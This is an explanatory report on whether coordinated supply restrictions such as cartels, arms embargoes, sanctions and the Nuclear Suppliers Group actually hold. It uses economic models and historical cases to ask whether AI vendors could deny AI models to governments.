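# Do coordinated supply restrictions hold? Supplier cartels, arms embargoes and sanctions as evidence on denying AI to governments

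## What is a coordinated supply restriction, and how can one tell whether it held?

A coordinated supply restriction is an agreement among suppliers of a good to withhold it from a government, or to sell it only on common conditions. States have made such agreements for uranium enrichment equipment, rifles, machine tools and microchips. AI vendors (companies that sell access to AI models) or their home governments could make one for AI. The record of older restrictions is the main evidence on whether the target, meaning the government refused supply, would buy elsewhere.

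A target can get around a refusal in several ways. It can turn to an outside supplier, meaning one that can provide the good and has not joined the restriction. It can use diversion, in which intermediaries or false end users take delivery and pass the good on. Or it can make the good, or a substitute, at home. For AI, the equivalents would be a rival vendor, access that a third party resells, and the government's own model, perhaps built on an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with enough computing power can run.

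### The kinds of restriction

In an export control group, supplier states agree on a list of goods whose export needs a licence and on the criteria for granting one. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts four such groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). All four are informal and decide by consensus, so one member can block a new entry on a list, as Russia has done in recent years. The nuclear group has 48 members. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, it has no treaty and no formal means of enforcing compliance. The controls are legally binding through each member's own export law, which applies to companies on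 its territory. The nuclear group's rules don't name target states, but members require international inspection of a buyer's nuclear activities as a condition of supply, and almost all their refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside such inspection.

An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons to a state or armed group. The widest ones come from the United Nations Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A resolution binds every UN member if it "decides that all States shall" stop supplies, but is only a request if it "calls upon all States" to do so. Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, in *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, counted two mandatory embargoes from 1945 to 1989 and 27 from 1990 to 2006. SIPRI's *Arms embargoes* archive also lists embargoes imposed by regional bodies, including the European Union, the Arab League and the West African bloc ECOWAS,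 and covers both legally binding bans and purely political commitments. Many embargoes apply only to rebel forces, so they are less direct evidence of what a government can obtain.

Economic sanctions can restrict more than trade in goods. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines a US sanction in *Economic Sanctions* (2019) as any restriction or condition on economic activity with a foreign country or entity that the United States imposes for reasons of foreign policy or national security. This includes restrictions on loans and investment, and asset freezes. A state may impose sanctions alone or with others, and each state's law binds those within its own jurisdiction. To reach suppliers outside its jurisdiction, the United States also uses secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties for trading with the target. SIPRI distinguishes sanctions, which aim to change one target's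 behaviour, from export controls, which traditionally apply to every recipient. The measures against Russia since 2022 have features of both. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) describes export controls on 50 types of war-critical goods that a coalition led by the EU, the US, the UK and Japan aimed at a single country.

A company can also restrict supply on its own. It may decline to sell, or it may sell under usage terms, which are contract conditions that restrict what the customer may do with the product. These terms bind the customer who signs them, but rivals don't have to adopt them. A single company's refusal therefore becomes a coordinated supply restriction only if competitors agree to refuse as well. The current example of a single company's refusal is Anthropic, an AI vendor that the Pentagon blacklisted after it refused the military's terms. A California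 judge called the blacklisting unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A federal appeals court later upheld it (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

### Five measures of success

Suppose a government wants 1,000 precision machine tools for a missile plant, and the five leading makers refuse to sell until it admits inspectors. The government instead buys through intermediaries and from a sixth maker. The table gives invented figures for the outcome on each of the five measures for judging any restriction.

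| Measure | Question | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply stopped | Does the good still arrive? | 1,000 tools | 1,000 tools |
| Supply delayed | How long does the target wait? | 1 year | 3 years |
| Cost raised | What does the target pay? | $100,000 each | $250,000 each |
| Quality lowered | How good is what it gets? | All 1,000 meet the specification | 800 meet the specification |
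| Target's behaviour changed | Does it do what the suppliers wanted? | Refuses inspectors | Admits inspectors in year 4 |

The restriction failed completely on the first measure, because every tool arrived. But the government spent $250 million instead of $100 million, and since only 800 of the tools are usable, each usable one cost $312,500, more than three times the open price. It also waited two extra years. If it had had only $100 million, it would have bought 400 tools, 320 of them usable. A higher price can therefore reduce the quantity a government gets even when the restriction doesn't stop the supply.

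Research on sanctions has mostly looked at the last measure, and even there the count depends on who codes the cases. *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin 2002) describes the standard dispute. The economists Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott collected 115 cases and classed about 35% as successes, meaning that the sanctioning state achieved some or all of its stated goals. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined their 40 successes and accepted only 5. He attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force, found no evidence of the demanded concession in 8, decided that 6 were not economic sanctions, and classed 3 as indeterminate.

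A supplier who wants to deny a capability, though, may welcome a change in the target's policy but does not need one. Fruchart and colleagues argue for judging the flow of arms separately from the target's behaviour, and the two results can differ. Brzoska (2008), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes*, examined 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005 and found a notable effect on the target's imports in about 30% of them, with much more limited effects on its policies. Brzoska also assessed whether the states that imposed the embargo were satisfied with it. Their satisfaction is a poor measure of denial, because an embargo places little burden on them and they may be satisfied even if arms still reach the target.

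There is also some evidence that embargoes delay arms deliveries. *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?* (Klomp 2025) pooled more than 150 published estimates and found that embargoes reduced deliveries only weakly on average. Comprehensive, mandatory embargoes by several senders reduced them substantially, particularly in the first year. We would expect the effect to be strongest at the start if targets need time to find new suppliers.

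Russia since 2022 resembles the invented case in several respects. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the value of its imports of the 50 war-critical goods fell by more than half for an extended period, although its war industry needed more of them. China's share of the remaining imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only category in which Russia's imports have increased since the controls began, so the restriction did not stop their supply. In 2025 the premium Russia paid for Chinese machine tools settled near 300%, so it was paying roughly four times as much as China's other customers. Trade statistics do not record whether the Chinese machines are as good as those they replaced, but the coalition includes the world's leading makers, and Russia bought mostly from them before.

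How much the restriction raised costs overall is harder to say. The premium that Russia pays China across all 50 goods also reached about 300% in 2025. But the average premium over the world market price, across all of Russia's suppliers, stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have declined lately. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on method, and note that Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, are more confident. They found that unit prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had imposed no sanctions, and they read this as strong evidence that the sanctions worked.

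The value of trade can suggest that a restriction has failed even when the quantity supplied has fallen. Fortune (2025), citing research from the Bank of Finland, reports that the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell by 13%. The average price Russia paid therefore about doubled (1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2).

### Why the evidence is hard to read

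A government that has already ignored warnings is a likely target for a supply restriction, and it is also likely to spend heavily on getting around it. Nooruddin tested for this selection effect in US sanctions since 1945 by modelling together whether the United States had sanctions on a given country in a given year and whether those sanctions succeeded. The unmeasured factors behind the two outcomes had an estimated correlation of about −0.85. Factors that made the United States more likely to impose sanctions also tended to make them fail, so a success rate that counts only imposed sanctions probably understates what sanctions could do against other countries.

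Nooruddin also found that the larger the US share of a country's trade, the less likely the United States was to sanction it. Such countries may have given in when the United States threatened sanctions, in which case those successes are missing from the data. Or, as Nooruddin acknowledges, they may have been too valuable to punish.

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, defends the first explanation. A government that would rather concede than bear sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin, so most successes should come when sanctions are only threatened. His statistical analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory goals supported this. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of US sanctions against would-be nuclear states credible.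 Miller argues that from then on sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes, though they did not halt programmes already under way. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes went ahead, and sanctions against them had a low success rate because they had the least to lose.

Arguments of this kind need care, because anyone can claim that a restriction deterred attempts that never happened. Miller's version can be tested because he specifies which countries should have held back and from what date. He checked it against data for 1950 to 2000 and against the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. His argument depends on the threat being credible, and many threats are not. Fruchart and colleagues identified 21 public threats of a UN arms embargo between 1990 and 2006 and rated only 5 as credible. In 9 cases at least one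 permanent member of the Security Council gave the target military support after the threat. Only two threats, to North Korea in 1993 and to Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005, brought a significant short-term improvement without an embargo.

The threat of a restriction can also prompt the target to stock up, which would weaken the restriction before it started. Fruchart and colleagues looked for this and found significant increases in deliveries of major weapons in only two cases, both under contracts that predated the threat. They could not rule out that other targets had heard privately that a restriction was coming.

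Unrecorded trade, by contrast, makes a restriction look tighter than it is. Fruchart and colleagues found very little public data on transfers to rebel forces, especially of small arms and ammunition. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so Risinger and Hilgenstock had to rely on other countries' figures, and Russia's partners have a motive to hide their sales. They had no figures from the United Arab Emirates and incomplete ones from Hong Kong and Kazakhstan, though they estimate that their data still cover 97% to 98% of Russia's imports. Diversion is even harder to trace, because Hong Kong and Turkey import so many of these goods from the coalition that nobody can attribute a rise in shipments to smuggling. In two important categories of microchip, Hong Kong replaced the volumes that coalition countries used to sell directly to Russia, which could mean that coalition-made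 chips still arrive indirectly. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

Even perfect trade records would not show what the target would have bought, built or done without the restriction. A government with full arsenals imports few weapons whether or not an embargo is in force. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia had enough stockpiles and arms factories to meet its own needs and supply other embargoed parties, so low imports there are little evidence that the embargo held. Changes in behaviour are just as hard to attribute to an embargo. UN peacekeepers were present during 17 of the 27 embargoes that Fruchart and colleagues studied, and their presence seems to have improved the target's conduct in many of them.

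Governments have the same difficulty with their own policies. Officials at the US Treasury, State and Commerce departments told GAO in 2019 that they could measure a sanction's impact on its target but struggled to separate its contribution to wider policy goals from other factors. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) adds that the agencies had set no measurable targets for the restrictions on Russia. The agencies judged that export controls had "hindered but not completely prevented" Russia from getting US military technology, but they had not decided beforehand how much leakage would count as failure.

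Researchers either estimate what would have happened without the restriction or compare the target with other buyers. GAO estimated how the Russian economy would have grown without the events of 2022 and found that actual growth that year was about 6 percentage points lower; for 2023 and 2024 it found no statistically significant difference. The 2022 estimate cannot separate the effects of the invasion from those of the sanctions. The price studies compare the target's prices with those other buyers paid, which controls for worldwide changes in the price of a bearing or a chip but not for the war. A government that urgently needs microchips might well pay above the market price even if every supplier were still willing to sell.

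## When will suppliers keep an agreement not to sell?

A government that most suppliers refuse will often pay a premium to the rest, as Russia has since 2022, so each refusal makes a sale more profitable for anyone still willing to sell. Economists have studied a similar temptation in price cartels, whose members agree to sell less or charge more than they would if they competed. Much of what they learned also applies to agreements that deny a good to a government, but the threat that deters cartel members from breaking their agreement mostly does not.

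### Secret cheating and the value of future profit

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that rival firms want to collude and asked what stops them. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement earns more than one that keeps it, because it can cut its price slightly and take customers from rivals who still charge the agreed price. Once the rivals notice, they match the cut and the advantage disappears. Stigler therefore treated enforcement as mainly a matter of detection, or "a problem in the theory of information".

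Whether a supplier is caught cheating depends on who its buyers are. Suppose each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1% chance of letting a rival hear of it. If 100 customers get the discount, the chance that some rival hears is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 customers, it is nearly certain. Stigler concluded that cartel members will secretly cut prices for a few large buyers but charge small ones the agreed price. He also predicted that collusion would work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because everyone can see any undercutting. A government under a supply restriction is a large buyer with strong reasons to hide its purchases, so a supplier that secretly sells to it has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

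Later economists showed that firms can sustain collusion without an enforceable contract if they expect to keep meeting in the market. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set out the standard derivation. Suppose n firms make the same good at the same cost and share a total profit π equally in each period. Let δ be the weight they put on profit one period ahead, so that with δ = 0.9 a euro next period is worth 90 cents today. A firm that always keeps to the agreed price earns

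(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)].

A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns π once. The others then compete the price down to cost, and it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for δ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each member of a larger cartel has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. If δ reflects only the interest rate, four firms can collude at rates up to 33% per period, and ten firms at rates up to 11%.

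A period here is the time rivals need to react. If a firm can profit from cheating for four periods before rivals respond, the threshold for two firms rises from 0.5 to 0.84. Possible entry also raises the threshold, because a firm has less future profit to lose if an outsider may soon compete it away. With a 50% chance of entry in each period, two firms need a δ of 0.67. Innovation has the same effect, and Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is less of a worry in innovation-driven markets.

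Meeting the condition makes collusion possible, but firms may still compete. In his MIT economics lecture *Dynamic Competition*, Ellison points out that the same game also has an outcome in which everyone competes from the start. He thinks unspoken collusion is much less common than the formula suggests, partly because real firms cannot see everything their rivals do.

### How long price cartels last

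*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the evidence on private cartels, both legal and illegal. In the larger samples, cartels lasted an average of 3.7 to 10 years, typically about five. Many broke up within a year, while some lasted for decades. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

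These figures cover only the cartels that were detected. Most of the estimates collected in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* put the share of cartels ever uncovered at between 10% and 33%. Prosecutors may never notice a cartel that collapses within months, which would bias the averages upwards, but nobody knows how undetected cartels differ overall.

Secret cheating ends fewer cartels than Stigler's account might suggest. In case studies of 19 industries, Levenstein and Suslow found that entry by outsiders ended just over a third of the cartel episodes and bargaining problems about a quarter. Cheating ended only three, or fewer than 10%. In the larger samples, cheating and disagreement together accounted for 24% to 59% of breakdowns, but those figures do not separate secret price cuts from open quarrels over market shares. Among the 81 recent cartels, almost 80% ended with antitrust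 action and only six broke up mainly through cheating.

Durable cartels seem to have organised themselves to limit cheating. Some sold through a joint agency, so members had no prices of their own to cut. Others reported their sales to a trade association or an auditor. About a third of the 81 cartels compensated members whose sales differed from the agreed allocation, and Levenstein and Suslow found that these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may have caused the breakups, or cartels already in trouble may have been more likely to retaliate.

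Good organisation may also explain why large cartels do better than the formula predicts. In a sample of US cases collected by Richard Posner, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Levenstein and Suslow note that trade associations usually helped run cartels with many members.

Fear of retaliation still matters in some cases. The American chemical company Dow had agreed to leave certain regions to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from punishing a breach, Dow began selling there.

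Outside suppliers have brought down cartels quickly. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had decided to abandon it.

These durations are not forecasts of how long an export control group will last. Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels such as OPEC because states have aims other than profit and different ways to enforce agreements. States that restrict exports also don't face antitrust prosecution, the most common reason the recent cartels ended. But their agreements can still fail if new suppliers enter the market or members can't agree on terms.

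### Why denial needs a different kind of discipline

A price cartel rewards its members for keeping the agreement. A supplier that agrees to deny a good to a target loses the sale, and its only gain is whatever value it places on the target not having the good. But it gives up less than a cartel member does, since it can keep selling to everyone else.

Price cartels can also survive some sales by outsiders, but denial fails if any willing supplier can meet the target's needs, however small that supplier's share of the world market. The vitamin B6 cartel was still operating when Chinese producers held 3% of the market. If its members had instead tried to keep the vitamin from a government that needed less than 3% of world output, those producers could have supplied everything that government needed.

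An agreement not to sell is what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called a "weakest-link" problem. In such a problem, the total amount of a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it, equals the smallest individual contribution. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote this as X = min(xᵢ), where X is the total and xᵢ is the contribution of member i. If a supplier that refuses to sell counts as 1 and one that sells counts as 0, then X is 1 only when every capable supplier refuses. In Hirshleifer's two-person case, each person matches the other's contribution up to the level he would himself prefer, so the less willing of the two sets the total. A denial agreement likewise depends on the least committed supplier with an adequate product, which may be a supplier that never joined.

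One advantage of weakest-link problems is that nobody can leave the work to others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong experimental evidence that people free-ride less when the smallest contribution sets the total than when the largest does. However, the participants moved in turn, so later players could respond to earlier ones. A supplier often has to decide without knowing whether a competitor has already sold in secret.

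Punishment is the greater difficulty. When a member of a price cartel cheats, the others can punish it by selling more at a lower price. If the members of a denial agreement responded to a forbidden sale by selling too, they would defeat the purpose of the agreement, because the target would get more of the good, probably at a better price.

Something else therefore has to keep suppliers from selling. A government can prosecute its own exporters or use secondary sanctions against foreign ones. Suppliers that also compete in other markets could retaliate there, and Ellison describes a model in which firms support collusion in one market by threatening punishment in another. Members could also compensate whoever loses most by refusing to sell, much as the more durable cartels compensated members for uneven sales.

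*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some theoretical support for such arrangements by showing that institutions can sustain extra cooperation without an outside enforcer. This result applies to "weaker-link" goods, a milder case in which the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones also count. Research on sanctions coalitions also treats enforcement as a central problem.

### A model of refusal

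Suppose a supplier must decide once whether to sell to the target. Let q be the chance that all other capable suppliers refuse, v the value this supplier puts on denial, s the penalty it would suffer for selling, and m its profit on the sale. Refusing brings it v with probability q. Selling brings it m − s. It therefore refuses if

q·v + s ≥ m.

If v = 10, m = 4 and s = 0, in any common unit, and three other suppliers each refuse independently with probability 0.8, then q = 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. Refusing is worth 5.1, which is more than 4, so the supplier refuses. With ten others, q = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and refusing is worth only 1.1. The supplier then sells unless the penalty is at least about 3, even though it cares about denial as much as before.

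The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of suppliers. If there is no penalty for selling, the supplier will refuse only if it expects each of the others to refuse with at least the probability in the last column.

| Other suppliers | Chance that all refuse (q) | Value of refusing (q·v) | Choice if s = 0 | Penalty needed | Probability needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.0 | Refuse | None | 40% |
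| 3 | 0.51 | 5.1 | Refuse | None | 74% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.3 | Sell | 0.7 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | Sell | 2.9 | 91% |

The expected penalty s depends on the chance that a forbidden sale is detected. If the authorities catch one such sale in four, they need a fine of about 12 to create an expected penalty of 3.

So far we have taken the 0.8 as given, but each supplier's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and they face the same problem. Suppose four identical suppliers are each certain that the other three will refuse. Then q = 1, refusing is worth 10, and all four refuse. If instead each is certain that the others will sell, then q = 0, refusing achieves nothing, and all four sell. Both outcomes are stable because the suppliers' expectations prove correct and none gains by changing its choice alone.

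A penalty of at least 4 would remove the bad outcome, because a supplier would then refuse even if it knew the others were selling. The good outcome requires v + s ≥ m for every supplier. If even one supplier values denial at only 1 and faces no penalty, it will sell even when it is sure the rest will refuse.

Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a related weakest-link game in which each participant knows only its own costs. They too found several possible outcomes, even when the participants started out alike. A public commitment or an inspection scheme may therefore change the outcome by raising q, even if it leaves everyone's profits the same.

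The model's most doubtful assumption is that suppliers decide independently. Ten suppliers under one government's export law may all refuse together or all sell together. If each still refuses 80% of the time, q is 0.8 instead of 0.11, and an eleventh supplier with v = 10 and m = 4 refuses without any penalty. Refusals by some suppliers can also push up the price and lead another to sell. With ten other suppliers, this could reduce q to zero. With three others, q cannot fall below 0.4, where the supplier in the example does equally well by selling or refusing. A group of suppliers under the same law may therefore hold better than a smaller group whose members answer to different governments.

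The model also keeps m fixed, although the last willing seller can usually charge more. If a premium raises m from 4 to 6, the supplier with three competitors sells, because refusing is still worth only 5.1. Competition among sellers would lower the premium, but it would still help the target by letting it play suppliers off against each other, as the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues in her theory of the nuclear market.

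Other simplifications make refusal look harder than it may be. The model leaves out the value of delaying the target or raising its costs, which a supplier might care about even if someone else eventually sells. It also leaves out a supplier's objection to making the sale itself, whatever others do, which would work like an addition to s. If the target can punish suppliers for refusing, though, the loss from that punishment should be added to m.

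### Limited-capacity and copyable goods

The model assumes that one sale gives the target everything it wants, which is often untrue of manufactured goods. Suppose a government wants 1,000 machine tools within a year and five makers can each spare 200. If one of them sells, the government still lacks 800. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a firm with limited capacity also gains less from undercutting a cartel, because it cannot serve all the customers it attracts.

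This can remove the need for trust. If the value of denial is proportional to the number of tools withheld, and withholding all 1,000 is worth 10 to each maker, then withholding 200 is worth 2. If the profit on the whole order is 4, the profit on 200 tools is 0.8. Each maker then does better by refusing to sell, whatever the others do, so "all sell" is no longer stable. But a high enough premium can reverse this. If the profit per tool triples, a maker earns 2.4 by selling 200 tools, which is more than the 2 it gains by withholding them.

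Hirshleifer allows for cases between a simple sum and a pure weakest link by giving the smallest contributions the most weight. Goods that each maker can produce only in limited amounts are usually closer to the sum, because each refusal reduces what the target can get. They become weakest-link goods if the target needs so little that one maker can supply all of it, or if the target can wait while a willing maker expands its factory.

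One supplier that breaks the agreement can supply every buyer with a copyable good, such as a weapon design or a piece of software, at almost no extra cost. Detecting the sale afterwards also does less good, because nobody can take back a design that the target has already copied. A cartel can return to its old price after a price war, and a machine-tool maker can stop deliveries and withhold spare parts, but once a design has been copied, the remaining suppliers can withhold only later versions and technical help. A penalty therefore has to deter the first transfer, since there may not be another to prevent.

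AI models can fall into either group, depending on how a government gets them. A vendor that runs a model on its own computers needs computing power for each customer and can cut a customer off. A government that has a copy of the model's parameters, as any government can with an open-weight model, no longer depends on the vendor. If other vendors refuse to sell to that government, it loses at most the difference in quality between their models and the best one it can copy.

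## Did the Nuclear Suppliers Group keep nuclear technology from states that wanted it?

The main nuclear supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974, using plutonium it had made with imported civilian technology. Since then very few governments have managed to buy a complete plant for making bomb material. Some have obtained designs and parts instead, and the group's members have made exceptions for buyers they favoured. Scholars disagree about how much the group slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

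### India's test and the first guidelines

India had bought its technology in a competitive market. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) traces the negotiations through declassified documents. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. British officials had already worried that they were "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain gave India a reactor design. Canada and the United States together supplied a larger reactor without requiring international inspection. American firms built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with the plant that separated plutonium. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from the larger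 reactor and was separated by an American-designed process.

By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, already restricted nuclear exports. Its parties may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect how the buyer uses them. From 1971 fifteen supplier states met under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree which equipment this covered. Members of this Zangger Committee decided from the start that its decisions would not be legally binding, according to the history reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty and did not want to join a committee tied to it. India had not signed the treaty either.

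The US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, discussed a new suppliers' group with his staff ten weeks after the test. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan. Stewart (2025) reconstructed the negotiations that followed in *Finally a functional regime*, mostly from British archives. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted members to insist on "full-scope safeguards", under which a buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Without that condition, a government could accept inspectors at an imported reactor but keep them out of a plant it had built itself.

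In 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did. France refused. It regarded the treaty as discriminatory and would agree only to harmonise export rules so that suppliers did not undercut each other for commercial advantage. On this question the least willing member set the standard for everyone, much as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link problem.

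The first guidelines, which the group adopted in January 1976 and published in 1978, therefore required inspection only of what members exported and what the buyer produced with it. The buyer also had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, to guard them, and to pass them on only with similar assurances. Members promised "restraint" in selling the two most sensitive kinds of plant, enrichment and reprocessing, which have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb.

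### Fourteen years without a full meeting

After a full meeting in September 1977, the group did not meet again until March 1991. French officials argued that another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicion that the suppliers were ganging up on them. But in 1978 they told Britain that they would not block one if the others wanted it, and West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union did want to continue meeting.

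The United States had lost interest for its own reasons. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about reprocessing, and France had privately agreed to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. Carter's administration launched a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later told Stewart that this had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

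The guidelines stayed in place, but members had no regular forum for dealing with goods the guidelines did not cover. Pakistan was already buying such goods. In 1974 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had given his government the European company Urenco's designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. He went home to run the enrichment programme in 1975 and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to buy what it needed, mostly dual-use goods that the 1976 guidelines left out. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

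In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical components with many ordinary industrial uses. It asked manufacturers to stop selling them to Pakistan, but in October 1978 ministers were still deciding whether to require an export licence. British diplomats then approached five countries whose companies made suitable inverters and six more whose companies might make them. They did not approach a third group of possible suppliers, which included the Soviet Union, China, India and Brazil. Some of the countries they approached introduced controls, but slowly, and the controls varied widely in what they covered.

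Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated these controls if it had still been meeting. That might have delayed Pakistan somewhat. But Britain avoided the group partly because it feared the Soviet Union would exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer, and partly because France preferred informal contacts. Both reasons would still have applied if the group had met every year. Pakistan also had its first machines running within about two years of the British warning, so faster coordination could more plausibly have slowed the programme's growth than prevented it.

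### What the discovery of Iraq's programme changed

After the Gulf War in 1991, the coalition discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme with foreign help. Stewart considers this the main reason the group became active again. But Carlton Thorne, who chaired its working group on dual-use goods, said that officials already knew about the problem and that the war created the political support for an early agreement.

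France had also changed its mind. By March 1991 it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and in August 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The condition had become easier for all members to accept because it no longer threatened their trade with each other.

At a meeting in Warsaw in the spring of 1992, members agreed to require full-scope safeguards for all significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. They also adopted a second control list, for dual-use goods, and agreed to meet at least once a year. Members also agreed to tell each other when they refused a licence, which makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to place the same order with another.

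Accounts differ on whether members banned sales of the most sensitive plants, those for enrichment and reprocessing. Gheorghe writes that they agreed to a ban. Stewart found that they could agree only on "exercising restraint", and that the question stayed on the agenda for much of the next two decades. The later guidelines fit Stewart's account better. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies*, they allow a member to transfer such a plant if the buyer has accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

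### The case for an effective cartel

Gheorghe calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group "a highly effective suppliers' cartel". In her theory, suppliers compete for market share and loosen their terms to win contracts. The great powers want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but they can discipline suppliers only by cooperating with each other. She therefore expected many new nuclear states while the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, fewer once they began to cooperate in the mid-1970s, and fewest after 1991, when the United States had no equal.

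To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from twenty archives. She then compared the number of suppliers and sales with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons. The table gives her counts and the rate per decade calculated from them.

| Period | Relations between the great powers | New nuclear states | New states per decade |
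|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense US–Soviet rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Milder US–Soviet rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | United States dominant | 1 (and South Africa gave its weapons up) | 0.4 |

The decline fits Gheorghe's theory, but ten states are not many to divide among three periods. She counts India from 1974, while some other researchers don't, because India described its test that year as a peaceful explosion. If India is counted later, the first period has six new states and one of the later periods gains one.

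Gheorghe's sales figures are more direct evidence, since the group restricts exports. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, and the few that followed came with strict inspection. However, she counted only whole facilities that one state supplied to another, so her totals leave out trade in parts, including Khan's purchases in Europe. Her data can therefore show that the market for complete plants closed, but Stewart's archives show that Pakistan could still buy components. Complete plants are also easier to control, because a sale is large, takes years to arrange and needs a government's approval.

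South Korea is her best example of a buyer whom the suppliers stopped. President Park Chung-hee began seeking a way to build nuclear weapons at short notice in 1969, after the United States told its allies to do more for their own defence. His government approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American analysts estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years if the purchases went ahead. The United States put pressure on all three governments. France agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul cancelled the French deal. Washington threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. By January 1976 Seoul was backing down, and by 1981 it had given up.

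The suppliers clearly denied South Korea what it wanted, but it's harder to credit the group's rules. The group adopted its guidelines in the same month that Seoul began to give way, so most of the pressure came before the guidelines existed. South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence, and Miller used the same case to argue that threats of sanctions deter dependent countries. Denial of supply and the threat of sanctions are compatible explanations, since an American threat would have been less effective if France had still been willing to sell. Together they suggest that one powerful state with leverage over both the buyer and the sellers mattered more than the text of the agreement.

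Romania supports the theory less well. From 1964 to 1978 it played Western suppliers off against each other. In 1968 the head of Canada's state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" when he saw Canada's offer. Canada went on to win the contract. In 1978, two years after the group adopted its guidelines, a French company sold Romania laboratory equipment suitable for separating plutonium, at a much lower price and with less intrusive inspection terms than an American competitor offered. By 1985, Romanian scientists had used the equipment to extract plutonium.

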